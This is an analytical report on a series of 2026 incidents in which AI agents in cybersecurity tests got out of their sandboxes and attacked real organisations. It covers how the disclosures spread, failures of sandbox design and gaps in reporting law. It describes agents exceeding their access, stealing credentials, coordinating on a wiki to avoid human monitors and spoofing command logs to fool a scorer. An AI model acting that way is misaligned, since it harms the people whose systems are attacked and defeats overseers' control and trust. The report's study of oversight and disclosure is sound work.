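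Alderson instead replies that the companies relied on detecting bad behaviour when they should have made it impossible. OpenAI's alert of 27 June supports this argument. He also criticises another OpenAI environment, where the network rules blocked one type of request that sends data out and allowed access to a cloud provider's entire storage service. Agents could get past both rules. He says that every security specialist he knows would have rejected the design.

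Some of his criticism is less well supported. He infers from Anthropic's decision to block outbound traffic by default that its clusters previously had no good outbound controls, but they may have had weaker or less consistent ones. He also complains that neither company had promised to run hacking tests only on clusters with no internet access. Anthropic's August document, which he quotes, had made offline sandboxes the default for such tests, though it allowed exceptions and did not require the whole cluster to be offline.

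Another possible defence is to keep the safeguards that released models have. OpenAI found that running its agents with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is still about seven. The real effect might be larger or smaller because the agents recruited one another, but even one agent can be enough to start an attack if it finds a way out and leaves directions for others.

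Chan told Axios that tighter sandboxes help but that it is hard to build one that can contain something much smarter than its builders. Thiergart similarly believes that containing such systems can only buy time. Detection will therefore remain necessary, and OpenAI now says that prevention, detection and mitigation must work independently of each other.

But the boundaries that failed in 2026 weren't at that limit. Irregular's was already open when the model started, and AISI had opened its own. Agents at OpenAI did find unknown flaws, but in a server that someone had given internet access for convenience. Operators could have closed each of these openings without building a sandbox that no model can escape. They could then have focused monitoring on the few remaining connections, with a rule to stop the run if a model used one for anything other than its intended purpose.

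## What public incident reports changed

Between 16 July and 18 September 2026, six organisations disclosed attacks by AI agents on real systems, all of which had started in test environments. Several of them then tightened their sandboxes, but an organisation that discovers its own failure has reason to act whether or not it publishes anything. Better evidence that disclosure made a difference would be one organisation looking for a problem, or fixing one, because of another's report.

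### The chain of disclosures

| Published | By whom | When it knew | Part played by earlier disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The same week | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI, on the Hugging Face intrusion | 20 July | OpenAI's own alert came first; Hugging Face's post probably helped it make the connection |
| 30 July | Anthropic | 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review |
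| 4 August | OpenAI, on Irregular's test | 29 July | Indirect, through Anthropic's private notice to Irregular |
| 4 August | AISI | 28 July | No documented link; AISI's own alarm |
| 5 August | Meta | Late July | Probably indirect, through Irregular |
| 18 September | Google | Late July | Probably indirect for the discovery; a newspaper's questions led to the announcement |

When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know whose model had attacked it. It had reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible. OpenAI would probably have found the agents without the post, because its investigation began with an alert about its own systems on 19 July. But the post gave OpenAI's responders a known break-in to compare with the credentials they found on 20 July.

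OpenAI disclosed its part quickly, one day after making the connection, but it could hardly have expected the matter to stay secret after the post. Hugging Face had also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

The next link in the chain is the best documented. Anthropic wrote that it began reviewing its hacking tests "in response to this incident", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave the same reason. No other organisation in the chain has said it searched its own records because of someone else's disclosure.

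Anthropic privately alerted Irregular on 27 July, three days before publishing its report, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) cites Irregular's statement that it informed all the relevant developers in late July. OpenAI therefore can't have learned of its second case from Anthropic's public report, and Meta and Google probably didn't learn of theirs that way either. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July may have led indirectly to all of these discoveries, because it prompted the review that led Anthropic to contact Irregular.

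AISI found its incident through its own security monitoring. The earlier reports may have made it easier for AISI to publish a week later, but its report doesn't establish that. OpenAI published its own report the same day. According to CyberScoop's coverage of that report, GPT-5.6 Sol reused GitHub tokens left by another agent to try to recover accounts. When both the tester and the developer describe an incident, outsiders can at least compare their reports.

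Google waited about seven weeks to confirm its cases. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that it did so only after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google was by then one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed such a breach.

Separate announcements also made the problem harder to understand. Constantin distinguishes four developers losing control of four models, which would be about what models can do, from a faulty environment at one supplier, which is about managing suppliers. For weeks, the public heard that developers had lost control of their models. In September, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) still described Google's case as an escape, although the connection had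 been open. A joint statement in early August would have been clearer and would have shown other clients of testing firms which fault to check for.

### Where a disclosure changed practice

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's announcement is strong evidence that disclosure can work. Within two days, Anthropic began a review that uncovered three incidents of its own, which might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer.

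OpenAI's announcement was useful because it alerted other developers to a problem they could look for in their own records, a model reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be closed. Anthropic could search for this without knowing exactly how the agents had got through OpenAI's package server.

Anthropic's own publication also led it to find a fourth incident. Anthropic had promised METR access for an independent review, and it found the incident while collecting transcripts for that review, before METR had reported anything.

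AISI received the same warning on 21 July and still ran its tests with open internet access from 25 July. OpenAI had described a break through a closed boundary, so AISI may have thought the warning did not apply to a network it had opened on purpose. Anthropic had stopped its own tests on 23 July but did not say so publicly until 30 July, two days after AISI's alarm. If Anthropic had announced immediately that it too had found break-ins, AISI might have had a better reason to pause.

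AISI later changed its rules because of its own incident, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). OpenAI's own incident likewise prompted most of its rebuilding, which began on 20 July, before the company had told the public anything. These changes are evidence that incidents alter practice. They provide little evidence about the effect of publishing incident reports, though outside attention may have made the work harder to neglect.

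A smaller change can be traced to Hugging Face's post. The company had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It had to use an open-weight model instead, which it could run on its own machines. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. This helped one victim with a problem it had described publicly, but Hugging Face was in an unusually good position to ask for access because OpenAI's models had just attacked it.

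Public pressure also affected how much OpenAI disclosed. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the intrusion. The next day, as executives at other AI companies demanded details, OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study. The report appeared about a month later. OpenAI might have written one anyway, but its public promise made the report difficult to drop.

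### Earlier warnings that changed little

Public reports alone did not make developers act promptly. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, which covers the model's abilities and risks, described a capture-the-flag exercise in which the target machine had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured management service in the test environment, used it to start an altered copy of the target, and read the secret it had been asked to find. OpenAI regarded this as ordinary troubleshooting, but also as an example of a model gaining more access when its assigned goal proved impossible.

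The o1 episode is uncomfortably similar to what happened in July 2026. OpenAI had described a model that dealt with an impossible task by exploiting the environment around it, and about two years later it ran ExploitGym with many tasks that no model had solved. But o1 had stayed inside OpenAI's systems and harmed nobody, so it is understandable that people read the episode as a curiosity.

Alibaba's December 2025 account of its ROME agent described a more serious incident, in which the agent opened a tunnel from a training server to an outside address. Anthropic's July report doesn't mention that incident as a reason for the review. The Hugging Face intrusion had an identified victim and came from the kind of test that other leading developers were also running. Those differences probably explain the stronger response to the intrusion better than publication alone does.

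OpenAI staff also had warnings that the public did not, including the first sighting of the message board in May and a complaint about monitoring that two employees reportedly sent to executives. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who, in an interview with *Time*, contrasted the "big warning shot" that outsiders saw with related incidents inside the company. If the employee is right, the people with the most information had become used to such incidents.

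OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ slightly on these signals. The technical report, as quoted by Axios, says some of them "could have triggered" an earlier response, while the accompanying summary says they "should have". The summary's wording is more useful because with it OpenAI admits that staff had enough information to act, not just that a different outcome was possible.

An internal warning is easier to set aside than a public one because the managers who receive it also set the release date. Internal concern can still be enough, as when Anthropic began strengthening its own clusters in April without any public incident. But it didn't look at the tests run by outside firms until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to three months later.

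### What the reports left out

OpenAI's August report left out some of what its agents had done on other people's websites. On 4 September a research group, the Nightingale Collective, published evidence that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the group found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

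According to Fortune (2026), agents used the pages to exchange advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, and one agent responded by directing the others to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. This suggests that someone at the company knew about the activity, though it is unclear how much that person understood or whom they told.

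Other researchers then found traces of the agents' activity elsewhere. Fortune (2026) describes close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. The agents' requests had also exposed one user's access key on a university's public statistics page. Volunteers using public logs had found activity that readers of OpenAI's reports would not have known about, though it was far less serious than the takeover of Hugging Face's servers.

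The known extent of OpenAI's problem also grew with each announcement. The first, on 21 July, named only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later OpenAI added four accounts on four other services, and "a few accounts" connected with other tests. The Straits Times reports that by 23 October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Unauthorised activity can be much less serious than a break-in, so the total isn't a count of break-ins. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether most of these organisations received unwanted edits or lost credentials.

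The list would be shorter if OpenAI had examined fewer records, so the company deserves some credit for continuing to search after the first embarrassing discovery.

Google defended its silence partly by saying that Gemini had done no damage. Gulf News reports that the company also compared the episode to a bug bounty exercise, in which researchers find weaknesses and report them to the organisation concerned. Google did tell the three companies afterwards, as a researcher would. But nobody had invited Gemini to break in, whereas a company that offers a bug bounty invites researchers to test its systems and sets limits on what they may do.

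Google also reasoned as if it owed disclosure only to the victims. They did need to hear first, and telling them privately may have been enough to protect their systems. But other clients of testing firms needed to know things like how the open connection had gone unnoticed, and Google could have published that without naming the companies.

If a developer does not disclose an incident, it may well go unreported, because the victims may not know that it happened or what caused it. Hugging Face detected its own intrusion, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not detected theirs. An ordinary company that notices a stolen password being used has no obvious way to tell that an AI test caused it.

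The first explanation in a fast disclosure may also be wrong. On 21 July OpenAI said that all the evidence suggested its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Anthropic's report of 30 July listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that its most recent model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Later reruns suggested that this model may have stopped by luck. In both cases a quick report was still better than none, since Anthropic's review could not have started on 23 July if OpenAI had waited until it fully understood why its models had acted as they did.

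### What outside reviewers could see

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, is the most detailed outside check on any of these incidents. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and enough access to its models to analyse them. This let them correct the explanation of the agents' goals, which they could not have done from OpenAI's written summary alone.

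Their limited access matters when others cite the work as verification. They studied only agents that had taken part in the message board at some point, a small share of those OpenAI had launched, so they couldn't say how the rest behaved. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims or assessing its planned repairs.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' text, apart from a general description of the terms. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. The investigators stated at the top that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, they would have had to disclose that. This safeguard helps, but readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what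 was important.

The later pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring gave readers weaker protection because OpenAI had the right to redact it, but it still produced findings that embarrassed the company. Outsiders cannot tell what other unfavorable findings, if any, OpenAI removed.

Anthropic's offer to METR, as stated, looks broader because it includes all transcripts from the incidents and the chance to run the models involved. By running the models, a reviewer can change one detail of a situation and see whether the model still attacks, which isn't possible with transcripts alone. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, from the upload to PyPI, and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. That is a sensible reason to restrict publication, but it doesn't apply to a reviewer who has agreed to keep the victims' names confidential.

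### Which reports the law requires

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited a legal duty when it disclosed its first incidents. Existing AI laws would have required little of them, because those laws mainly cover harm much greater than a sandbox failure usually causes.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Two categories of incident, loss of control and interference with model weights, qualify only if someone dies or is injured. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the Act sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The summer's known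 incidents were far below that threshold.

The remaining category, which fits more closely, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it. ExploitGym was designed to make models attack software, not OpenAI's own controls. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale spoofing in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, where the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run.

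A regulator could argue that these records are part of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, since the investigators found no case in which an agent's stated aim was to fool people. A duty to report is therefore arguable but not clear. The argument is weaker for the Irregular cases, where models used an open connection. During AISI's test, Mythos 5 used deception against a software maintainer and other strangers, but this category doesn't cover them.

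New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it covered none of these events because it takes effect only in January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law, so a similar sandbox failure next year would probably raise the same questions about severity.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental-rights law. Stolen credentials or deleted records might qualify if the damage were large enough. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. That probably exempts OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never meant to release. A released model that someone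 runs in a hacking test with its filters off is harder to classify.

Developers can sign an official code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has declined. The code is the closest thing to a rule for incidents like these, but the same doubt about testing remains.

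In these incidents, ordinary data-protection law would put the duty to report on the victim, not the developer. Under the EU's general rules, an organisation that holds personal data normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach. If the victim hasn't noticed the breach, that period doesn't start until the developer tells it.

It is also unclear whether criminal law applies. Marcus Hutchins, a security specialist, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking offences depend on someone knowingly breaking in, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. He also thought OpenAI's first disclosure was more publicity than an admission of fault.

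Companies that disclose incidents face consequences. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked it to preserve documents. These inquiries concern what the agents did, and Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI might have faced them anyway. But a developer whose victims have noticed nothing may avoid scrutiny by staying silent. Anthropic and Google were both in that position. Anthropic published within a week and attracted immediate scrutiny. Google avoided it for seven weeks, and might have avoided it altogether if a newspaper had not asked. A duty to report would make silence riskier, especially if regulators treated prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

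After the wiki episode, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that on 9 September OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, arguing that AI that speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Senator Blumenthal wants compulsory independent audits. A company's own framework can help, but the company decides what counts as misaligned and can change the definition.

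A new law would also have to specify who receives incident reports. Under California's Act, they go to a state office and are exempt from public-records requests, and under the EU's Act, they go to regulators. If OpenAI had reported the July intrusion only to officials, Anthropic would have had no reason to begin its review on 23 July unless one of them had warned it. The regulator would therefore need to send other developers and testing firms a description of the fault within days, with the victims' names removed.
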